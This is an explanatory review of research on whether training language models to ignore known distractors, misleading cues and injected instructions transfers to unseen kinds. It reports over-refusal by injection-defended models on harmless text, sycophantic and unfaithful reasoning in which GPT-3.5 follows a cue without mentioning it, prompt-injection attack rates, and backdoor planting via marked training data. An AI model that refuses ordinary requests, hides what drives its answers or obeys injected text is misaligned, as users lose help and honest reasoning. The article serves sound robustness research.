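# Does training against known distractors generalize to distractors nobody anticipated?

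## What is the difference between ignoring irrelevant information and knowing a list of distractors?

Neural networks, including large language models and image classifiers, often change their output because of something in the input that is irrelevant to the task. Developers respond with robustness training, which is any training intended to keep a model's behavior correct despite distractors, corruptions or attacks. This training uses examples of the kinds of interference that people have already noticed. Studies of how far it generalizes appear under several names, including distractibility, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), shortcut learning and adversarial robustness.

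Suppose Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa, so together they have 12. Adding that Liz has 4 peaches doesn't change how many Elsa and Anna have, but a model that counts all the fruit will answer 16. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, used this pair of problems in their prompts and built a test of 58,052 problems with one irrelevant sentence each. Of the problems that language models of the time solved without an irrelevant sentence, they still solved at most 18% under every inserted sentence.

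Other additions also don't change the correct answer. The user might write "I think it's 14, but what do you think?", or a search tool might paste a page on the history of lighthouses above the question. A distractor is content in an input that should not change the correct response but may change the model's response, such as the peaches, the user's guess or the lighthouse page. A distractor category is a group of distractors that work in the same way. Liz's peaches and Tom's 9 pears belong to one category, user opinions form another, and unrelated documents form a third. A training run's coverage is the set of categories it addresses. A held-out category is one that the experimenter knows about but keeps for testing, and transfer is a change in behavior on that category caused by training on others. An unanticipated distractor is one that nobody who designed the training or the tests thought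 of.

The boundary between one category and the next is partly a matter of choice. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measures how a preceding text shifts the model's raw score for "Berlin" as the next word after "The capital of Germany is". Among texts that don't mention Germany, "Computers are useful" lowers the score by 1.1, the single word "Calculator" lowers it by 0.2, and "The capital of France is Paris" raises it by 1.8, presumably because it demonstrates the format of the answer.

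### The invariance condition

Write x for the problem, d for a distractor, x + d for the input that contains both, and f for the model's response. The ideal is then

f(x + d) = f(x), for every d that leaves the correct answer to x unchanged.

This is an invariance condition, and one family of methods trains for it directly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) add a cue to a clean prompt, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer to 2 + 2, and train the model to behave on this "wrapped" prompt as it does on the clean one. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes the idea more generally as training a model to behave similarly across a set of related inputs.

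A model can be invariant to irrelevant information without being right. A model that answers 13 with and without the peaches is invariant, but so is one that answers "D" to everything. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, saw early runs of one method collapse to a constant answer and had to add a rule that excluded such models. Any claim of invariance therefore needs to be reported with the model's accuracy on clean inputs.

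The condition also requires more than steady average accuracy, which is weak evidence of invariance because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of random pseudo-words before exam questions and sampled each question 20 times with the padding and 20 times without. Their instability measure averages the absolute change in each question's chance of a correct answer, minus an allowance for sampling noise. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but the typical shift on a single question was 4.3 percentage points, and the worst-hit tenth of questions lost 19.7 points. For the newer GPT-5.5, the average moved by 0.3 points and the worst-hit tenth lost 10.0.

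The condition is difficult to apply because which additions leave the correct answer unchanged depends on the question, so no list of strings can settle it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with photographs of birds. The lake in the background is irrelevant when the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds by their anatomy, but it is the relevant feature when the task is to classify them by habitat. Likewise, a user's opinion is noise in the apple problem, where the answer follows from the premises, but it is evidence when the user asks which of two films they would enjoy. Factual questions on which the model is unsure and the user may know better fall between these cases. Consistency training as usually practiced treats the user's hint as noise there too, which is a substantive decision and arguably a mistaken one. Gupta and colleagues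 found that four such methods reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones.

### Distractors, shortcuts and adversarial inputs

A distractor is easy to confuse with a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Suppose the answer to every training problem happens to be the total of all the fruit in the text. Counting all the fruit then works perfectly in training but gives the wrong answer when Liz's irrelevant peaches are added. Here the distractor works because the model learned a shortcut, but not every distractor needs one. Pseudo-words predict no answer in any training data, and they still change models' answers. A shortcut can also be part of the original input, like the lake behind the duck, rather than something added.

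An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose to make a particular model fail, and adversarial training is training on such inputs. A distractor need not be deliberate or aimed at any model. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) analyzed a simple network and chose a small shift of the inputs that tripled its error. The same shift left the error of a second network, equally good on ordinary data, almost unchanged. The two categories can overlap. For example, an attacker can plant a shortcut by slipping marked examples into the training data, so that the mark later triggers a chosen output. When the mark appears in use, it is both a distractor and an attack.

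### Two computations with the same training score

Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of word problems that include distractors, in this case mentions of other people's fruit and wrong guesses at the answer, until the model solves nearly all the problems correctly. At least two quite different computations would produce that accuracy.

In list matching, the model detects patterns it has met in training, such as a quantity attached to a person the question does not mention or a phrase like "I think it's", suppresses them, and answers from whatever remains. In relevance filtering, the model works out what the question asks for and uses only the statements that bear on it (Elsa's count, and the difference between Elsa's and Anna's). Relevance filtering leaves out the lighthouse page for the same reason that it leaves out the peaches, while list matching lets the page through because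 lighthouses are not on its list.

A model that ignores irrelevant information and a model that has learned a list of distractors give the same outputs on the trained categories, so accuracy on those categories cannot distinguish them. Neither can a training loss that depends only on outputs, or a test drawn from the same source as the training data. Which one training produces depends on factors the data do not determine, such as the architecture, the initial weights and which computation is easier to learn.

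D'Amour and colleagues call this situation underspecification, and their simplest example comes from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, even with more data from the same weeks. Many pairs of β and D therefore fit the counts equally well, but the peaks they predict can differ by orders of magnitude.

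Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a visual counterpart by training a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network could solve the task using shape, location or the number of white pixels, and testing it on new images made in the same way cannot show which one it uses. When the researchers moved the objects, performance fell to chance, so the network had learned location.

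Something close to list matching also turns up in language models. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, which hides instructions in a text so that a model follows them instead of doing its proper task. The attacks in the training data tend to appear late in the prompt and use a small vocabulary. Given two harmless exam questions in one prompt, a defended Llama 3 model refused the second 90% of the time, compared with 4% before the defense training, and the first only 6% of the time. Inserting a single word common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", raised refusals of harmless requests by up to 50%, while technical words of similar length did not have that effect. These defenses score well on standard attack benchmarks, but their reliance on surface features shows when harmless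 text happens to resemble an attack.

A real model may not use either computation in pure form, and it could instead give less weight to everything outside the question. Kukreja and colleagues found about ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) through which irrelevant context does part of its damage. They identified the heads on a factual-recall task, then blocked the heads' access to the context on four other tasks, which recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. If many categories of distractor cause harm through the same components, training that weakens those components will protect against new categories even if the model never judges relevance. Success on a new category is therefore evidence against list matching, but it doesn't establish that the model filters by relevance. To establish that, a test must also include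 content that looks like a distractor but bears on the answer.

### Four levels of test

Suppose each training problem contains one sentence about a third person's fruit, always just before the question. The easiest test uses new distractors of the same kind, such as a sentence about Tom's 9 pears in a problem about marbles. A model that only matches sentences against a list of known kinds of distractors will pass this test.

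A harder test changes the distractor's wording or position, for example by putting the pears in a subordinate clause or after the question. Gupta and colleagues trained two small open models on prompts that always began with a suggested answer, then tested both kinds of change. New wordings in familiar positions made little difference, but changing the position made a large one. When the hint was at the front, every method removed at least 72% of the cases in which a wrong hint had changed a correct answer. When the same hints were at the end, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that mixtures of distractor types hurt performance more than any single type, even with the total length of irrelevant material held constant.

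The next test uses a held-out category of distractor. The developer trains on fruit and wrong guesses and tests on the lighthouse page. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses this design. It trains on suggested answers and tests on other cues, including a distracting fact and a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation. Many papers, however, use "held-out" to mean new questions with the familiar distractor, which is the mildest test. Gupta and colleagues ask authors to state which they mean.

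The last level is the unanticipated distractor. Researchers can't deliberately include one in a test, because any distractor they write down becomes part of a held-out category. Held-out categories are therefore only a substitute, and how good a substitute depends on whether the kinds of distractor that experimenters leave out of training resemble the kinds nobody has thought of. Statistics can only partly help with that problem.

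### Comparing results across studies

Experiments on this subject use different models, tasks and scores, so a common yardstick is useful. Let h be the harm a distractor category does, for instance the share of correctly solved problems that the model gets wrong once the distractor is there. Training changes h from h₀ to h₁, and the proportional improvement is

r = (h₀ − h₁) / h₀.

The transfer ratio is r on the held-out categories divided by r on the trained ones. In every invented example below, training cuts the harm on the trained category from 40% to 10%, so r for that category is 0.75.

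| Outcome | Held-out harm before | Held-out harm after | r, held-out | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | 20% | 5% | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Partial transfer | 20% | 14% | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| Zero transfer | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Negative transfer | 20% | 26% | −0.30 | −0.4 |

The ratio is an informal aid for reading results, not a standard metric. It is unstable when training barely helped on the trained category, because the divisor is then close to zero, and it means little when h₀ was very small. An average over several held-out categories can also hide that some improved while others got worse. One method that Gupta and colleagues tested reduced how often the model Gemma followed wrong hints. The rate fell from 49.0% to 11.6% for the trained cue and from 54.6% to 42.1% on average for five other types, a ratio of about 0.3. For one of those five, an argument in favor of a wrong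 option, the rate rose from 73.7% to 82.3%.

Harm should mean how much the distractor lowers accuracy, which raw accuracy with the distractor present doesn't show. The training method in *Lost in the Noise* also raised accuracy on problems with no distractors, and if only raw accuracy were measured, a general gain like that would be mistaken for transfer. Shi and colleagues guard against this by dividing accuracy with the irrelevant sentence by accuracy without it.

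Comparing with the untrained model is still not enough, because any further training can change how distractible a model is. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on its own answers, with the same general instruction data but no hints in the questions, and got two thirds of the full method's reduction on the trained cue. On Llama, the other model, the same control increased hint-following. Training with a different aim can also make models more distractible. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that models tuned for reasoning about images were more sensitive to meaningful but irrelevant visual content than their base models, although the two groups were about equally robust to ordinary image corruption. h₀ should therefore be measured on a copy of the model that has had the same amount of further training on the same questions, with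 the distractors removed.

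## Does training on some irrelevant text protect a model from other irrelevant text?

Training language models on irrelevant sentences, documents, chat histories or stray instructions usually helps when the test contains the same kind of text. Very few of these experiments leave a whole category out of training, so they don't show whether a model that has learned to ignore stray sentences will also ignore a stray chat log. In the most instructive result, from 2017, a reading model trained on added sentences learned mainly where in the paragraph those sentences appeared.

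### How easily irrelevant text still distracts models

Shi and colleagues wrote their irrelevant sentences from templates so that they could vary one property at a time. In a problem about fairground tickets, the added sentence might give the length of a trip to the bus station or a shoe size. It might mention the main character's father or a stranger, and its number might be close to the others in the problem or far larger. For the OpenAI models of the time, the sentence's overlap in wording with the problem affected accuracy, while the size of the number hardly mattered. The models could still solve the problems. When they produced 20 solutions to each one, at least one was right in up to 99.7% of cases. Adding a single worked example with an irrelevant sentence to the prompt also raised accuracy. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues tried clauses that sound more relevant,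 such as a remark that five of the kiwis in a problem are smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five.

NoisyBench, the benchmark in *Lost in the Noise*, covers newer models and more kinds of irrelevant text. It takes questions from eleven existing datasets on document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use, and adds a random document, a random chat history or a "hard negative" to each. A hard negative is a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. All seven models scored lower on average with each kind of irrelevant text, by between 7.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash with random documents) and 80.6% (a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with hard negatives).

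The second figure overstates the damage. The average is a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down, and one of the small model's tool-use scores fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The plain average of the same eleven scores fell by about 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard negatives lowered the harmonic mean by 38% and the plain average by 29%. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 33% on one set of questions that require several documents, but only from 88% to 83% on competition mathematics. The paper also attributes Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from 94.0 to 60.5 on BBQ, a test of social bias, to random text, but 60.5 is the score with hard negatives. With a random document, the score fell only to 90.0.

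Text that resembles an instruction is a particular problem for models built to follow instructions. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a test that uses leftover text of the kind found in ordinary documents, such as an editor's note to revise a paragraph or the words "Output as JSON". Each item gives the model one task, such as translating a document, and hides three of these leftovers in the document. The model passes only if it does the task, keeps the format and obeys none of the three. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) passed 66% of the items and the largest (235 billion) passed 38%. Reasoning made the small and medium-sized standard models worse, but it helped the family's three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word.

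Su and colleagues suggest that larger models read too much structure into a document and so mistake its notes for commands. As evidence, they compared the improbability each model assigned to distracted responses and to correct ones. The ratio fell from 2.24 in the smallest model to 1.30 in the 32-billion-parameter one, so the larger model distinguished less between the two. However, the distracted responses all came from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, which weakens this evidence. Larger models of the same family may assign its writing a higher probability for reasons unrelated to distraction.

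In some models, average scores hid more damage from random pseudo-words than they did in GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.5. Zhang and colleagues found that Mistral Large 3 lost only 3.0 points on average on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but 53.2 points on the worst-hit tenth of the questions. The affected questions differ between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' question-by-question changes was 0.00, so one set of fragile questions wouldn't work for training every model. Ordinary post-training doesn't remove the weakness and can make it worse. On the worst-hit tenth of questions, the base version of Google's Gemma 4 12B lost 24.5 points and the instruction-tuned version lost 40.7.

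### A reading model that learned where the distractor was

The clearest case of list matching predates today's language models. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, used SQuAD, a dataset in which a model answers a question by copying a span of words from a Wikipedia paragraph. Answers are usually scored with F1, which measures how much the copied words overlap with the correct ones. According to one paragraph, John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The model correctly answered "Elway" when asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The model changed its answer to Dean.

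A program generated these sentences. It altered the question, swapping words for their antonyms and names or numbers for similar ones, so that the new sentence could not answer the original question. It then took a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list ("Jeff Dean" for any person) and combined the two into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, which produced up to five versions, and the test used whichever version hurt the model most. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human readers' F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but only to 89.2 when the version was chosen at random.

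Jia and Liang then trained a model called BiDAF from scratch on the original examples plus a copy of each with an uncorrected distractor at the end, and a control model on the original examples alone. For the last test, they put the distractor at the start of the paragraph and changed the list of fake answers, so that the one for any person was Charles Babbage.

| Test (F1) | Trained without distractors | Trained with distractors |
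|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Same construction as in training | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| New position and new fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

If harm is the loss of F1 relative to the test without distractors, training removed 89% of the harm from the familiar construction and 13% from the modified one, a transfer ratio of 0.15. The modified sentences still imitate the question and offer a false answer, so they belong to the same category as the familiar ones. Only their position and wording changed, which makes this a test of the second level, and the model failed it. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

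Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, repeated the experiment with a stronger model and got nearly the same result. After training on the original construction, the model scored 79.6 F1 on that construction and 46.9 on the modified one, again a transfer ratio of 0.15. Moving the distractor to the front without changing the fake answers was enough to lower F1 to 52.0, so position accounts for most of the failure.

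To fix this, they placed each training distractor at a random position and drew its fake answer from all the answers of the same type in the training data. This training raised F1 on the modified test to 77.1, compared with 83.5 without a distractor, and removed about 85% of the harm. This is a first-level result, because positions and fake answers now varied in training as well.

In a side experiment, Wang and Bansal trained a model on distractors that were always in the middle of the paragraph. It scored 74.7 when the distractor came last and 74.3 when it came first, although it had seen neither position in training. A model trained on distractors that always came first scored 79.8 on that position and 60.2 on the last. So the training data did not need to cover every position. The two models probably differed because ignoring the middle is a poor rule, since correct answers are often there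 too, whereas ignoring the first sentence hurts accuracy much less.

Two later studies did test across categories. They trained reading models against small changes to the numerical representations of words, chosen using the model's gradients, and then tested them on Jia and Liang's added sentences. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that the best-trained model also scored highest with added sentences, but attributes this largely to that model's better performance on ordinary questions. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports an F1 gain of about 5% over an untreated model on the added sentences, and about 1% more from a refined method. This training also improved performance on ordinary questions, so the gain from transfer is probably smaller than these figures. Both studies test the third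 level, but the two categories are about as different as text distractors can be, so a weak result between them is only weak evidence about more similar categories.

### Distractors that look like relevant sentences

A model could recognize SQuAD distractors by their position. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built GSM-DC, a benchmark of arithmetic problems in which a sentence's wording and position are much weaker clues to its relevance. Each problem starts from a graph in which each node is a quantity, such as the number of Zion Markets in the Science Park, and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. A program picks the quantity to ask about and the chain of quantities needed to compute it, then turns quantities outside the chain into distractors. A distractor may depend on the chain, but nothing in the chain depends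 on a distractor, so adding distractors doesn't change the answer. The program then writes relevant and irrelevant quantities in the same sentence templates and shuffles the sentences.

In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question is how many meat markets the Arts Campus has. The problem also gives the number of T&T Supermarkets on the Engineering Campus and defines the number of seafood supermarkets as the sum of three quantities that are all needed for the answer. A solver can see that the seafood supermarkets are irrelevant only by working back from the question.

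Models without special training did poorly at this. GPT-4.1 got every step right on 26% of five-step problems with one distractor and 2% of those with fifteen. Yang and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 30,000 problems with solutions of up to 15 steps, using no distractors, a small, medium or large number of them, or a mixture of these amounts. The scores below are the percentage of problems in which every step was right.

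| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | Up to 15 steps, without | 16–22 steps, with distractors | 16–22 steps, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 82.0 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| Light | 64.8 | 67.3 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 69.4 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Heavy | 78.0 | 82.3 | 18.6 | 19.9 |
| Mixed | 73.2 | 78.1 | 15.3 | 15.6 |

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on light distractors was enough to remove nearly all of the harm that distractors cause. On problems of up to 15 steps, adding distractors lowered the score of the model trained without them by 46 points, and the scores of the other models by between 2.5 and 4.9 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that training on heavy distractors gives the most robust model. That model did score highest on problems with distractors, but its lead comes mostly from better problem-solving in general, since the model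 trained on light distractors had also become worse at clean problems. They also conclude that difficulty matters more than variety, but their mixture varied only the amount of distracting material, so it doesn't show what a variety of categories would do.

The paper calls the problems with 16 to 22 steps "out-of-distribution", referring to the length of the solution. The distractors come from the same procedure as in training, and because the size of the graph is capped, longer solutions leave less room for them. At 22 steps, every version of the model got only about 6% right. These results are informative about long chains of arithmetic, but they test distractors only at the first level, new instances of a familiar category.

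Still, GSM-DC is better evidence of relevance filtering than most tests at that level. Relevant and irrelevant sentences share their templates and vocabulary, so a list of suspicious phrases would help a model little, and a model that does well must in effect trace which quantities the answer depends on. These results don't show whether that procedure works outside the template language, for example on a page about lighthouses that has no place in a problem's graph of supermarkets.

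### Rewarding a model for finding the useful part

The choice of training method also matters. *Lost in the Noise* compares three methods on a training set called NoisyInstruct, which pairs questions with distractors, helpful hints, or both. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the reference answers. Outcome-reward reinforcement learning lets the model write its own reasoning and rewards it when a second model judges the final answer correct. The third method adds another reward when the model copies or paraphrases the helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning. The averages below are again harmonic means over the eleven NoisyBench datasets.

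| Model and distractor | Before training | Fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome reward plus reward for finding the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, random document | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, chat history | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard negative | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, random document | 45.5 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, chat history | 49.4 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
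| Qwen3-30B-A3B, hard negative | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

For Qwen3-4B with random documents, the last column of the paper's table lists an average score of 55.5, a gain of 55.4% over the untrained model. However, the mean of the eleven scores in that row is 44.7, a gain of 25%, which is closer to the gains in the other rows.

Fine-tuning made both models much worse. The paper attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during further training. If so, the drop may have little to do with distractors. Reinforcement learning helped, and the extra reward helped more, although the combined gain on the larger model was only one to three points. The extra reward makes sense because a reward for the final answer alone is the same whether the model used the helpful passage, remembered the answer or guessed it. During training with the extra reward, distractors led a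 shrinking share of reasoning traces astray, so at least part of the improvement came from better resistance to distractors and not only from a general gain in accuracy.

NoisyInstruct contains the same three categories of distractor as NoisyBench: random documents, chat histories and hard negatives. The documents and chats come from other collections, and the researchers checked for overlap, so the trained models did not just memorize the test. But this is still a test of the first level, because a model that had learned to skip encyclopedia pages, chat logs and passages in the style of the hard-negative generator would pass. Training on two of the three categories and testing on the third would have been a small change and would have given much stronger evidence about transfer. Some NoisyInstruct examples do favor relevance filtering, because they contain both a hint and a distractor, and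 a model that ignores everything around the question loses the hint too.

Su and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, and their test goes slightly further. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 items in which the task and the document with its stray instructions arrived in one message. The pass rate on that format rose from 54.0% to 66.0%. It rose from 60.0% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), but only from 63.4% to 66.3% when the document came one turn before the task. Scores on two general tests of instruction-following rose by less than a point, so a general improvement in following instructions does not explain the gains. This is a second-level test because the arrangement of the prompt changed, while the stray instructions came from the same pool of about forty types in training and testing.

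### Marking the text that the model should obey

In a different approach, Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, trained models on prompts that put each instruction and each piece of data in its own labeled block. A separate block names the instruction to carry out and the data to use, so the model has less to decide. To teach the models to rely on that block, the researchers added up to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data to each example as decoys, and left the correct output unchanged. A model that chooses text by its position or commanding tone gets these examples wrong.

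Shbita and colleagues tested two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on prompt injection. When the attack was in a text to be processed, its success rate fell from 100% with conventional training to 0.1% with the new training on the smaller model, and from 96.3% to 0.02% on the larger. When it was in a tool's output, the rate fell from 99.2% to 5.6% on the smaller model and from 52.8% to 3.1% on the larger. Average ability did not change for the smaller model and fell by only 1.4 points for the larger, mostly in mathematics.

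The training data included 130,000 examples of injected instructions, 80,000 of them in tool-use tasks, so these are first-level results. It also isn't clear how much the decoys and the injection examples each contribute to the protection, because the models had both. The researchers also tested some kinds of attack that the design does not cover. On the smaller model, the success rate of attacks hidden in data fell from 97% to 15%. The rate fell less for attacks in which the user gives the harmful instruction directly (82% to 63%) and for attacks that build up over many turns (85% to 72%). Treated as held-out categories, these last two have transfer ratios of about 0.3 and 0.2. However, they hardly count as distractors, because the harmful text is the instruction that the pointer names.

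For ordinary distractors, the pointer has a different limit, which is that someone else must have sorted the text beforehand. It can protect a model from any kind of unwanted text, even kinds nobody foresaw, but only if that text is in a block that the pointer leaves out or marks as data. Liz's peaches would be inside the data block that the model has to read, and the block's label would not help the model decide whether to count them.

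### Signs of a shared weakness

Some evidence suggests that protection may transfer between categories of irrelevant text, though few training experiments test for this. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 pseudo-words, random tokens, web pages, and earlier rounds of unrelated questions and answers. The changes that different kinds of text caused on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. So if one kind of irrelevant text hurts performance on a question, another kind is somewhat more likely to hurt it too. But the correlations are low, so most of the effect must still be specific to the kind of text.

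Results from Kukreja and colleagues suggest a stronger overlap. They used unrelated sentences and Wikipedia paragraphs to pick out certain attention heads. Blocking those heads' access to the context also recovered 57% of the accuracy lost on GSM-DC and 59% on Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems, where the distractors resemble the relevant sentences. It recovered 49% on questions about Wikipedia passages and 63% on questions about medical abstracts. Extending the block to twenty heads, some of which the models also use to read helpful context, cut the average recovery to 31%. Training that only weakened a model's attention to its context would presumably face the same trade-off.

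Blocking attention heads changes a model after training, and someone has to specify which part of the prompt is context. It doesn't show that training on one category of irrelevant text would weaken the same heads. The direct test would be to train a model on stray sentences alone, then measure separately how much documents, chat histories and stray instructions distract it. The closest published experiments on language models start from misleading hints.

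## Does a model trained to ignore one misleading cue ignore others?

Training a language model to ignore a user's suggested answer also makes it less susceptible to several other misleading cues. The protection is less than half as strong as against the trained cue, and a few cues keep almost all of their effect. More recent experiments test whether protection transfers between less similar inputs, for example from hints about exam answers to attempts to extract harmful information, but their results are harder to interpret.

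### One trained cue, eight others

The most direct experiment is in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. A misleading cue can change a model's written reasoning as well as its answer. For example, on a question about oil spills, GPT-3.5 reasoned that a spill usually leaves plants with fewer nutrients and chose option A. When the prompt favored option B, it argued that oil can break down and add nutrients. The model almost never mentioned the cue, so someone reading the argument for B could not tell what had caused it.

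In bias-augmented consistency training, the researchers first ask the model a multiple-choice question without any cue and save its reasoning and answer. They then add a cue to the question, here a remark in which the user suggests one of the options, and fine-tune the model to give the saved response. Nobody has to know the correct answer, because the saved response is the model's own, right or wrong. The researchers picked the suggested option at random, so the user was sometimes right. If the suggestion had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggests, and the cue would still have influenced it.

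They trained on 10,000 of these examples, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions, and tested nine cues on tasks that did not appear in training. For most cues, they measured harm as the increase in how often the model picks a certain wrong option when the cue points to it, compared with when there is no cue. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, they measured how often the model changes its answer. A control model had the same amount of fine-tuning on its own answers to questions without cues.

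| Cue | Harm, untrained (%) | Harm, control (%) | Harm, trained (%) | Trained ÷ untrained | Trained ÷ control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained cue) | 23 | 16 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
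| Black square that marked right answers in earlier examples, now beside a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Examples in which good bets always paid off, then one that did not | 34 | 33 | 25 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Wrong answer planted in the model's own turn | 33 | 32 | 25 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Order of two texts to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
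| Average of the eight held-out cues | 43 | 38 | 27 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Compared with untrained GPT-3.5, training removed 86% of the harm from the suggested answer and an average of 37% from the other cues, a transfer ratio of 0.43 (0.37/0.86). Some of that improvement didn't come from practice at ignoring cues, because the control model also improved, by 28% on the suggested answer and 12% on the other cues. Compared with the control, the reductions are 81% and 28%, a ratio of 0.35. Gupta and colleagues found a similar ratio, about 0.3, for a small Gemma model, although their models answered with a single letter without reasoning first.

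Resemblance to the trained cue doesn't predict which cues lose their influence. A wrong answer planted in the model's own turn and a worked example with a wrong answer both present an option as correct, much as the user's suggestion does. Yet the planted answer kept 74% of its influence and the worked example only 29%. The black squares contain no words and can influence the model only through a pattern in earlier examples, where a square appeared beside the right option. Training still removed over a third of their influence relative to the control. A model that only matched cues against a list of suspicious phrases could not show this drop, so the experiment is evidence against pure list matching.

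The transfer depended heavily on variety within the one trained category. The researchers had GPT-4 write 64 slight paraphrases of the suggestion, added a negated version and varied where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. The held-out cues kept 63% of their influence after this varied training, compared with 80% after training on a single version and 88% with the control alone. Relative to the control, varied training therefore reduced the cues' influence by 28%, and training on a single version reduced it by about 9%.

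Two tests found no transfer. The first tested whether the order of two texts affected how the model compared them, and the trained model did no better than the control. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contains no separate misleading text to ignore. The second test reworded each question in ten ways without changing its answer and measured how much the model's answers varied, in bits of entropy (zero when all ten answers agree). Untrained GPT-3.5 scored 1.01 bits, and both the trained model and the control scored 1.10. So the model seems to have learned something about added text that points to an answer, but nothing about irrelevant variation in general.

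As one would expect, the training slightly reduced accuracy on tasks that explicitly require a model to repeat a user's mistakes, from 52.4% to 45.0%. It did not reduce performance on a general test of instruction-following.

### Why arguments are harder to ignore

An argument for a wrong option was the most harmful cue in the experiment, and it kept 89% of its influence after training. Chua and colleagues guess that most of their cues work by anchoring the model on an option, while an argument gives the model flawed steps to copy into its reasoning. In two later experiments, training made arguments for a wrong option more harmful. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, training Gemma to ignore a suggested answer made it more likely to follow a wrong argument. The other experiment is described below.

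Another, simpler reason may be that a model can safely ignore a bare statement that the answer is B, at least on questions it can work out for itself, but it has to follow an argument to know whether the argument is any good. Consistency training shows the model what to answer when the extra text is absent, so it gives the model no practice in judging text that might be relevant. In the terms used earlier, this looks more like giving less weight to a class of additions than like relevance filtering.

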